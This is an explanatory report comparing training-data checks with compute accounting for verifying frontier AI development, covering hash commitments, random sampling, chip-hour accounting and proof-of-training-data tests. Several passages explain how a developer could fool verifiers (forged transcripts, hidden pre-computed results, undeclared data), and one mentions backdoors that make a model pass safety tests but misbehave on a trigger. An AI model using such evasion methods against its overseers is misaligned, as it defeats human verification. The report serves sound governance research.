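# Verifying and controlling frontier AI through training data, compared with compute

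## How a model is trained and what there is to verify

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies build them, and governments have begun to set rules for how they do it. Most proposals for checking compliance rely on compute, the computing power used to train and run a model, because the chips that supply it are expensive, scarce and hard to hide in large numbers. Verifiers could also examine training data, the text, code and images that a model learns from. This data shapes what the model can do, so a verifier who knew what a developer had used could learn things that counting chips would not reveal. How useful training data is for verification depends on how developers make models and what they could conceal in the process.

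### From text to weights

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program sets the weights. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For text, the examples are split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training produces a file of weights that contains no list of the examples used, which is much of the reason training data is hard to verify.

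Developers train a model in stages, each of which uses data and compute differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect raw material, largely from the internet, and curate it by removing duplicates and harmful or useless pages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little skill at following instructions. Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training adjusts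 the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

Outsiders know little about how most advanced models are made. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its models are far smaller than frontier models, but the developers published the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering for spam, length and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team added scientific PDFs, code and other sources, then drew a pre-training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens from the combined data. They trained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, as follows.

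| Stage | Data | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Mid-training (selected pages plus maths, code and question-answering tasks) | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs | about 1.5 days on 512 chips per run |
| Training on long documents | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day on 1,024 chips |
| Post-training | about 45 billion tokens for the whole Olmo 3 family | about 9 days, including trial runs |

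The post-training figure comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which also converts the counts into storage. The pre-training data takes up 23.7 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives, and the post-training data takes up 180 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

Building the base model took over 90% of the compute. The post-training data was less than 1% the size of the pre-training data, yet Ettinger and colleagues measured gains from every step of post-training in their reasoning model. A verifier who checked only the stages that used most of the tokens or chip time would miss an important part of training.

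In reinforcement learning, much of the data does not exist when training starts. The developer prepares the problems in advance, but the model writes its answers during the run and learns from them. Developers are doing more of this kind of training. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which took roughly 12% as many chip-days as pre-training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a "massive shift" among leading models from ever larger pre-training, which was the pattern from 2018 to 2023, to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model.

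### Provenance and composition

One of the two things a verifier can ask about a dataset is its provenance, meaning where the data came from and who handled it. The mathematical papers in Olmo 3's pre-training mix, for instance, came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers took them from RedPajama, a dataset that stops at April 2023. Anyone tracing one of those papers back to its original would have to follow it through the work of two other groups and depend on the records each group kept.

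Composition is what the data contains and in what proportions. A rule against training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, for example, is a rule about composition. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set, which has about 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 (14%) come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, 186,000 (9%) are Python programming exercises, and 150,000 (7%) come from the largest single set of mathematics problems.

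Knowing what training data contains does not establish where it came from, or the reverse. An entry that reads "mathematics, 7%" does not show whether teachers or another company's model wrote the problems, and a complete chain of custody for a web archive does not show what is on the pages.

### Checking a developer who may lie

Ettinger and colleagues note that even the training mixes published for Olmo 3 are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. Any dataset a developer hands over is a claim about a run, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. That is easy with an open research project, but a regulator has more reason to doubt a company with a product to protect, as a government does with a rival government. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying training data as an open problem, alongside verifying what computing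 clusters have been used for.

The idea of governing AI through such checks on data is recent and began as part of a scheme for monitoring chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. An inspector can learn almost nothing from a snapshot alone, so the developer would also keep a training transcript, consisting of the data in the order it was used, the settings, and the checkpoints. Inspectors would test whether the training described in the transcript produced the snapshot. If it did, they could examine the data for forbidden material, such as code for cyberattacks. To protect trade secrets, these checks would run on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust.

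Shavit treats the developer as a "covert adversary", a party that will break a rule for gain, but only if it can still appear compliant. A check therefore only has to make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, rather than make cheating impossible. It also has to avoid accusing honest developers.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) treat the verification of training data, previously part of the chip-monitoring scheme, as a separate problem. They define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. They reject the obvious procedure, retraining the model and comparing the weights, as too expensive, since a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. Retraining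 also wouldn't reproduce the weights exactly, because small random effects in the hardware make two runs with the same data and settings end in slightly different weights. They therefore looked for cheaper tests.

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) moved the discussion from checking to policy. It defines "frontier data governance" as the policies and practices that monitor and control data during AI development to reduce risk, from reporting duties to limits on who may buy certain datasets. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that data rules could remove harmful material before training, whereas compute rules do not control what a model is trained on, and tests of a finished model come after it has already learned from its data. They concede that the main weakness of their approach is that data is hard to control. Anyone can copy it almost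 for free, using it does not use it up, and a hard drive is much easier to hide than a data centre. They present data governance as a complement to compute rules and model testing.

A verifier would have to check more than the training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks. The starting point is that developers and data centre owners declare what they have and what they did with it.

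| Task | What the verifier must confirm | A violation it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared training runs and other uses of compute happened as described | A developer reports a harmless dataset in place of the real one |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | A developer truthfully declares data with banned biological sequences and hopes that nobody notices |
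| 2A | Known data centres did no large undeclared work | A developer trains a second model in a registered data centre and leaves it out of the declaration |
| 2B | No large undeclared data centres exist | A state builds a computing cluster in secret |

If all four hold, no large-scale use of AI compute can have broken the rules. But a sensible cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues put a scheme's overall chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its weakest task. Researchers have since used the framework. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, targets 1A and 2A by monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world.

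"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The framework therefore covers a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data, but it may not cover a rule on all of the data, because a developer could break that rule with a small amount of computing, and a dangerous collection of documents may well be small.

Training data is the direct subject of 1A and 1B, but for 2A, a truthful account of one model's data leaves most of a developer's work unexplained. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. These are shares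 of spending, and research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the actual operations. The remainder could still include a lot of work that no published dataset describes. Shavit similarly concedes that a company that discloses its training transcripts has not shown that it trained nothing else.

### Commitments and random checks

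Nearly every proposal uses two simple tools, one to stop a developer from changing its claims later and one to work out how much a verifier should examine.

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string or to work back from the string to the file. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset therefore commits to that exact dataset. The developer can later show the dataset to a verifier in a secure setting, and the verifier can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file. If a file is short enough to guess, an outsider could hash guesses until one matched, so developers mix in a secret random number before hashing. A developer can also hash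 each part of a dataset separately and then hash the list of hashes, which makes it possible to open one part for inspection and keep the rest closed.

A commitment proves only that the file has not changed since, so a developer could commit to a false dataset. Shavit therefore suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins. Nobody knows at that point what weights the run will produce, so a dishonest developer cannot yet construct a false record that ends in those weights. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist in advance.

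The number of random checks a verifier needs to find a bad item depends on the share of items that are bad, and hardly at all on the size of the collection. If a share *p* of the items is bad, one random check misses the bad items with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. When *p* is small, that comes to about *n* = 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The verifier needs 299 checks if 1% of the items are bad, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

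The rule assumes that a check always detects a bad item it examines. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. The rule also assumes that the developer cannot predict which items will be checked or swap items after finding out, so the developer has to commit to them before the draw. In *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking training that one party carries out for another, the contractor commits to the record of the run before a random draw picks stretches of it for a committee to re-run. The contractor is paid only if every stretch passes.

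Large violations take fewer checks to find this way than small ones. Shavit applies a version of the rule to chip inspections, assuming an owner with 100,000 chips and a target of a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run within a month of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but only 60 a year to catch one about 400 times larger.

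The numbers can be much worse for documents. If a developer hid 1,000 dangerous documents among the 9.7 billion web pages left in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication, a verifier reading pages at random would have to read about 29 million to be likely to find even one. Choi and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to catch a false dataset that differs from the true one in a substantial fraction of its contents, and they consider it nearly certain that a practical check will miss one that differs in only a few places.

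## What compute can show a verifier and what data can show

Chips are easier to count than documents, but compute and training data also differ in other ways that matter for verification. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute a good target for regulators: outsiders can detect large amounts of it, its owners can exclude others from using it, anyone with access can measure it, and a few companies control its supply chain. The paper also rates data on these properties. Baker and colleagues add two more, which affect how far inspectors would have to intrude on unrelated activities.

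| Property | Compute | Training data | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Sastry and colleagues |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Sastry and colleagues |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Sastry and colleagues |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Sastry and colleagues |
| Specialisation in large-scale AI | Relatively specialised | Somewhat specialised | Baker and colleagues |
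| Physical footprint | Relatively large | Small | Baker and colleagues |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, so the reasons behind them matter more than the labels.

Compute and data differ most in how easy they are to detect. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The building around it can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a large power supply. Olmo 3's pre-training data, by contrast, would fit on a few hard drives, and Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a developer can also encrypt a dataset or move it through covert channels. An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models run there.

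The owner of a chip can cut off a user at any time, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data gets a "medium" for excludability because a company can keep a dataset private, but it loses that control once the dataset is published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict another kind of information, the RSA encryption algorithm. A developer can show a verifier that it has given up a chip by handing it over, but it cannot prove that it has deleted its last copy of a dataset.

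An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. An inspector can also count tokens, although the total depends on how the developer splits up the text. The bigger problem is that the count doesn't measure how useful the tokens are for training, since a billion tokens of celebrity gossip count the same as a billion tokens of virology.

Advanced chips have far fewer suppliers than training data. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on machines that only ASML makes, whereas anyone who writes online produces training data. Hausenloy and colleagues still see some points of control, because developers get part of their data through aggregators such as Common Crawl and vendors such as Scale AI. They also cite estimates that developers could exhaust the suitable public text between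 2026 and 2032, which would make the remaining sources more valuable and easier to regulate. They concede that synthetic data could undo this advantage.

High-end AI chips are specialised, so inspectors can watch them without watching much else. But developers of small, harmless models use much the same text as frontier developers, so a scheme that tracked large text collections would also cover many people whom nobody wants to regulate.

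### Checking token counts against chip-hours

These properties concern how easily a verifier can find and measure a resource, not what the verifier can learn from it. The main technique for learning from compute is compute accounting, which compares the chip time a data centre supplied with the chip time its declared work would need. If the two nearly match, the data centre did not have enough spare chip time for a large secret training run.

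For training, a simple formula connects compute to data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are, in practice, the model's weights. For each token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction, then about twice as many operations to work out how to adjust the weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this standard approximation to estimate the compute behind 15 models. A verifier therefore needs to know a model's size to estimate from its compute how much data it was trained on. Qwen3-8B and Trinity Large took similar amounts of compute, 1.7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24 operations, but Qwen3-8B processed 36 trillion tokens and Trinity Large only 17 trillion.

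Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure.

The next step is to convert operations into time. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training, according to an Nvidia figure cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering. No training run reaches this maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share they achieve is called utilisation. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the performance of AI hardware, reports that Meta achieved 38–43% on 16,384 H100s. At 40%, that cluster performs about 6.5 × 10^18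 operations a second, so the run would take 68 days, or 26.6 million chip-hours, without interruptions.

A verifier who had metered the chips could test a declared token count. If Meta had declared only 10 trillion tokens, training on them would account for 43 of the 68 days, leaving 24 or 25 unexplained. This is a useful check on the total that does not require reading the data.

Its accuracy depends on the utilisation figure. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Even within the narrow range for Llama 3, a developer who claimed 38% but achieved 43% could train on 2 trillion extra tokens in the same time.

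The verifier can close this gap by assuming that developers are very efficient, but this would cast suspicion on honest developers that are less efficient. *Deep Ignorance* measured 56% utilisation on H100s in its much smaller training runs. If a verifier assumed that Meta could do the same, the declared training of Llama 3.1 would account for only 48 of the 68 days, leaving 20 unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what is achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping developers to reach it.

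They also describe two other ways to do the accounting. A verifier could estimate operations from the chips' power use, but the energy per operation varies with the number format, memory traffic and cooling. Chips also repeat some calculations because that can be quicker than storing the results. This is one reason that utilisation in training Google's PaLM was 57.8% when counting every operation the chips performed, but only 46.2% when counting those the model required. The verifier could also check whether the pattern of power use and communication over time looks like the declared work. Nobody yet knows how easily a developer could fake such a pattern.

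The declared design of the model matters too. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only those. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights but uses 13 billion for each token. A verifier who counted all 400 billion would expect the training run to take about 30 times as many operations as it did, and the developer could use the difference to explain away a great deal of chip time spent on other work.

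If Meta had added one billion undeclared tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 long books, training on them would have taken another 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or about six minutes. That is 0.006% of the run. Meta noticed that the speed of its chips varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is at least 150 times as large, so no check based on chip-hours would find the extra tokens.

A developer could also avoid the extra six minutes by replacing a billion tokens of ordinary text with a billion tokens of forbidden material. The run would take exactly as long as before, and even a perfect count of operations would not reveal the swap.

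### What data checks add

Two training runs can use the same chips, last the same time and draw the same power even if only one of them includes viral genomes in its data. More precise measurements of compute would not distinguish them. A government that wants to enforce a rule about content, whether it concerns pathogens, stolen documents or another company's model outputs, therefore has to examine the data or the finished model.

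Baker and colleagues conclude that data and code checks alone cannot complete any of their four verification tasks. Inspecting a dataset shows what it contains, but not what other work the developer is doing. Data checks come closest to completing task 1B, which covers the properties of declared models and data, but a verifier can learn little from a clean dataset until something links it to a model.

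Data checks can protect other methods from fraud. For example, a verifier may re-run part of a training run to see whether it gives the recorded result. A developer could defeat this check by hiding pre-computed results in the training data for the program to load. Malicious data can also plant a backdoor, so that a model behaves well in safety tests but badly when given a certain trigger. Or a developer could disguise biological sequences as something else, and the verifier would approve the dataset without understanding what the model had learned from it.

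Data checks also support compute accounting, because a developer who wants to hide a second training run has a reason to exaggerate the first. Suppose Meta had declared 15.6 trillion tokens but trained on only 12 trillion. The declaration would still account for all 68 days, but the cluster would have been free for almost 16 of them, long enough to train Qwen3-8B five times. A verifier can catch this only by checking whether the other 3.6 trillion tokens exist, whether they look like real training data, and whether the model processed them.

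Baker and colleagues list several ways to examine a dataset. The verifier can compare its statistics with those of the kind of text it supposedly contains, or measure how well an existing model predicts it. A capable model can read it and look for anything suspicious. The developer can also show where a random sample came from by pointing to its position in a public dataset, naming the supplier, or producing the program that generated it. None of these methods is reliable yet. Suppliers can collude with a developer, and someone can plant a hidden message in a public dataset before the developer downloads it. Accepting only old public datasets would make planting a message harder, but the resulting models would be worse.

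How much a verifier needs to learn from compute and from data depends on the rule. Verifying a limit on how many chips a country may own requires only a search for undeclared data centres, without examining any data. A ban on certain content in large training runs is much harder to verify, since a single undeclared run could break it. Rules that require something are easier to verify than rules that forbid something. Baker and colleagues note that if a rule only requires a company to do certain work, the verifier just has to confirm that the work was done. By the same reasoning, a rule that every released model must be trained on some set of safety material would not require a search for secret data centres, because an undeclared run elsewhere would not break it.

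### Compute as a measure of capability

Governments have mostly used compute to decide which models deserve attention, a simpler task than accounting. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold but not the order's 10^26 threshold. Both thresholds are useful only if compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do.

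Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) that a model's size is not a reliable guide to what it can do. One of their examples is image segmentation, the task of marking out objects in a picture, which has military and civilian uses. UniLSeg, a specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a common test, while Google's general-purpose PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. They also imagine a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare, which might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. They conclude that regulators should examine models and data together. Like Hausenloy and colleagues, they favour removing dangerous material before training, and they add that existing laws on personal information, child abuse material and classified documents already cover some of the worst cases.

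The segmentation result is good evidence that a compute threshold will miss narrow, specialised models. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are dangerous partly because they can do many different things, and that range still takes a lot of compute. Gupta and colleagues also identify two problems with their own approach: a model can combine harmless facts from several sources into something harmful, and users can give it new documents after training. In both cases, even a perfect inventory of the training data would not show what the model could do.

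The link between compute and capability has weakened for general-purpose models too. In an essay written with Google DeepMind policy staff, the research group Epoch AI says that pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and describes three problems that have appeared since. These problems have different implications for data.

Some kinds of training produce much more capability per operation than others. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, from which OpenAI probably developed it. The additional training likely took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer before it answered. A verifier who knew which tasks OpenAI had used in post-training would have had a warning that they could not have got from the operation count.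 This favours data, though reinforcement learning poses a difficulty because the model writes much of the data itself.

Developers also use compute that the usual count leaves out. When a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its count omits the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. The EU AI Act counts such compute, but the Biden order did not. A provenance record is more useful here than an operation count because, if honest, it would show that the training data came from a stronger model.

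The remaining problem that Epoch AI identifies affects data as much as compute. With a web browser, a coding environment or more time to think, a model can do things that it could not do in a test without them, and records of its training would not reveal this.

Despite these problems, Epoch AI would keep compute thresholds to choose models for closer examination. Developers set approximate compute budgets before training starts, auditors can check them afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. No single measure of data has these advantages. The obvious candidate, the number of tokens, doesn't reflect what the data contains.

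*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, extends the argument about deployment. It distinguishes three sources of capability other than improvements to the base model: more computing time for each answer, better software around the model, and access to special assets such as classified data. In one of its examples, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, when a method was used to combine many attempts at an answer. A verifier could not have predicted that result from the chip-hours or the dataset behind the Qwen model.

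Special assets are a more complicated case. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have, which is a strong reason to care about who holds such datasets. But if a government agency buys access to a model and then adds classified documents to it, the developer may have declared all its training data, and all of that data may be harmless. A rule would then be better aimed at the holder of the documents. Goemans and colleagues propose keeping rules for developers and adding others that cover deployed systems, companies and cloud providers.

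The thresholds no longer match frontier models closely. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer stated that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the count includes reinforcement learning and calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

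This is a bigger problem for thresholds than for monitoring. A rule that began at 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models. Yet a training run of that size would still occupy the Llama 3 cluster for 179 days at 40% utilisation, and compute monitoring should be able to find thousands of chips running for months. But many other clusters could do the same run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, enough for roughly 1,200 clusters the size of the Llama 3 cluster. As training becomes more efficient, a verifier has to watch more clusters.

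Methods that get more out of each operation may also get more out of each document, so they don't give data an advantage over compute. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who needed less data could more easily assemble a dangerous dataset in secret.

Some developers are therefore looking for a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers this "directionally much better than just compute" because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities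 for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and noted that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it cannot measure what a model gains from it. A model also predicts text better if it has already trained on it, so a verifier who relied on loss would first have to establish that the test text was not in the training set.

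## Checking a training run against its declared dataset

A verifier can test a claim about training data by repeating small parts of the training. At each training step, the program adjusts the model's weights using a batch of examples. Given a training transcript, the verifier can start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded batches, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Methods built on this idea differ in which parts the verifier repeats, whose computers do the retraining, and how they prevent a developer from fabricating the transcript.

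### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for other purposes: to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check training work that a company had handed out to computers it did not control.

In this method, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings. The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test shows whether the weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, re-runs the intervals with the largest moves. Genuine training tends to move the weights in small steps, while a forger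 who takes shortcuts is likely to leave a big jump. To allow for hardware noise, the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded weights.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as training the model, since working backwards from the final weights takes no less work than working forwards. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) refuted this. It found that false records could pass with a fraction of the computing needed for training, because forgers can exploit the tolerance for hardware noise and influence which steps the verifier checks. It concluded that nobody can prove a check of this kind secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

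Even a working proof of learning would not be enough for a regulator, because it only has to defeat forgers who want to spend less than training costs. A developer hiding forbidden data has already paid for the real run and may be willing to spend much more on a convincing false record.

### Tying the weights to one dataset

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for a proof of training data. The verifier's tests must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject any transcript that names a different dataset, however much computing the developer can feasibly use to produce it. This standard requires *uniqueness*, which means the developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights if someone honestly trained on it. It also requires *faithfulness*, which means the verifier can tell when the checkpoints did not come from training on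 the declared data.

For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the random parts of training. A training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data, and it generates them all from one number, called the seed. In their scheme the dataset determines the seed:

seed = hash(hash(document 1), hash(document 2), …, hash(last document), *r*)

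Here *r* is a random number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public formulas turn the seed into starting weights and an order for the documents. The last documents in that order are held out of training as a comparison set, so the developer can't choose that set either. Changing one character in one document produces a new seed, and therefore unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. The developer can't tailor documents to the starting weights because it doesn't know those weights until it has fixed the dataset. If it edits the dataset after training, the new order will not match the old checkpoints.

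To see whether the order matches, the verifier needs some trace in the weights of what the model has just been trained on. Choi and colleagues found one in a brief form of memorisation. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss of *W* on the comparison set − loss of *W* on *d*

A high *M* means the model predicts a document better than similar text it has never seen. On average, *M* peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then declines. The change in *M* between consecutive checkpoints shows this effect even more clearly.

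This gives a simple test of the declared order. If the order is wrong, a document from a given stretch is as likely as not to show a larger jump than the typical training document, so counting the documents that do is like counting heads in a series of coin tosses. If 70 out of 100 documents show a larger jump, the probability of a count that high by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

A related test limits how much of the declared data the developer could have left out of training. The verifier finds the jump that only 10% of the comparison documents fall below and uses it as a threshold. Few documents that the model trained on will fall below this threshold, but about 10% of the documents that the developer declared and then skipped will, because they behave like the comparison set. If 5% of the declared documents fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about half of the declared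 documents.

The remaining tool is partial replay, taken over from proof of learning. The verifier re-runs a stretch and calculates

relative error = distance between re-run and recorded weights ÷ average distance of the two from the previous checkpoint

Dividing by the distance travelled puts stretches with large and small changes on the same scale. The full procedure then runs as follows:

1. The developer hands over the data, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
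2. The verifier hashes the documents, derives the seed, and confirms the starting weights.
3. For every stretch between two checkpoints, the verifier tests a sample of the documents for order and omissions. It also looks for sudden changes in the loss and for stretches in which the weights moved unusually far.
4. The verifier re-runs the suspicious stretches, plus some chosen at random.

With a 1% sample, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The verifier measures the loss on four sets of documents, each equal to 1% of the data, and measuring the loss takes about a third of the computing that training on the same text does. The 1.3% excludes step 4, in which the verifier re-runs part of the training. Choi and colleagues divided their main experiment into 18 stretches, so re-running one would have taken 5.6% of the computing used for the training run, about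 four times as much as the other tests together.

More frequent checkpoints shorten each re-run but take up more storage. At 16 million tokens per step, the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 975,000 steps. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps would fill roughly 790 terabytes at two bytes per weight, not counting the other data needed to resume training. Re-running the 1,000 steps between two checkpoints would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or a little over two days on 512 H100s. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier may not be able to afford suitable hardware. They suggest that the developer could re-run a chosen stretch itself and save more checkpoints, until the pieces between them are small enough for the verifier to check.

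### Which false claims the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| False claim | Simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spliced runs | The transcript switches from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint | Caught: the weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
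| Interpolated checkpoints | Blends of two real checkpoints stand in for training that never happened | Caught: the blends show no memorisation of the declared data |
| Omitted data | The developer skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | Flagged with a 1% sample; a re-run can confirm it |
| Added data | One stretch contains 50% extra web text, or 5% extra computer code | Missed by the memorisation tests, but the weights move unusually far and a re-run does not match |

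They also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of these models' training data. The omission test gave a poor estimate for the smallest model and good estimates for the two larger ones. Memorisation weakens towards the end of training, when the changes to the weights are smaller, but in the largest model it was still clear at the last checkpoints. The trend is encouraging for frontier models, although Llama 3.1 405B is about 400 times larger than the largest model tested.

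Added data is harder to find than omitted data because a memorisation test needs the document, and the verifier does not have the documents the developer did not declare. Re-running part of the training can expose them, but only if that part used them. If the developer adds data throughout the run, a few random re-runs will probably hit some of it. A large addition in one place makes the weights move suspiciously far. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape both checks, and that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. A small collection of dangerous documents would also go undetected. The scheme also requires the developer to have the whole dataset before training, which rules out reinforcement learning.

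### Data forging

A more basic objection to partial replay is also that a different dataset might explain the same weights. This objection comes from research on "unlearning", the removal of a person's data from a trained model, which privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR may require. Each training step uses only the average of the changes computed from the examples in a batch, so a batch of different examples can produce almost the same change. A developer could in principle take a true transcript, replace the batches that contain a disputed document, and present the result as evidence that the model was never trained on it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, called this forging and demonstrated it on standard models. They concluded that a training record can never formally prove that a document was absent, and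 that a developer can prove only that it followed a procedure that outsiders can audit.

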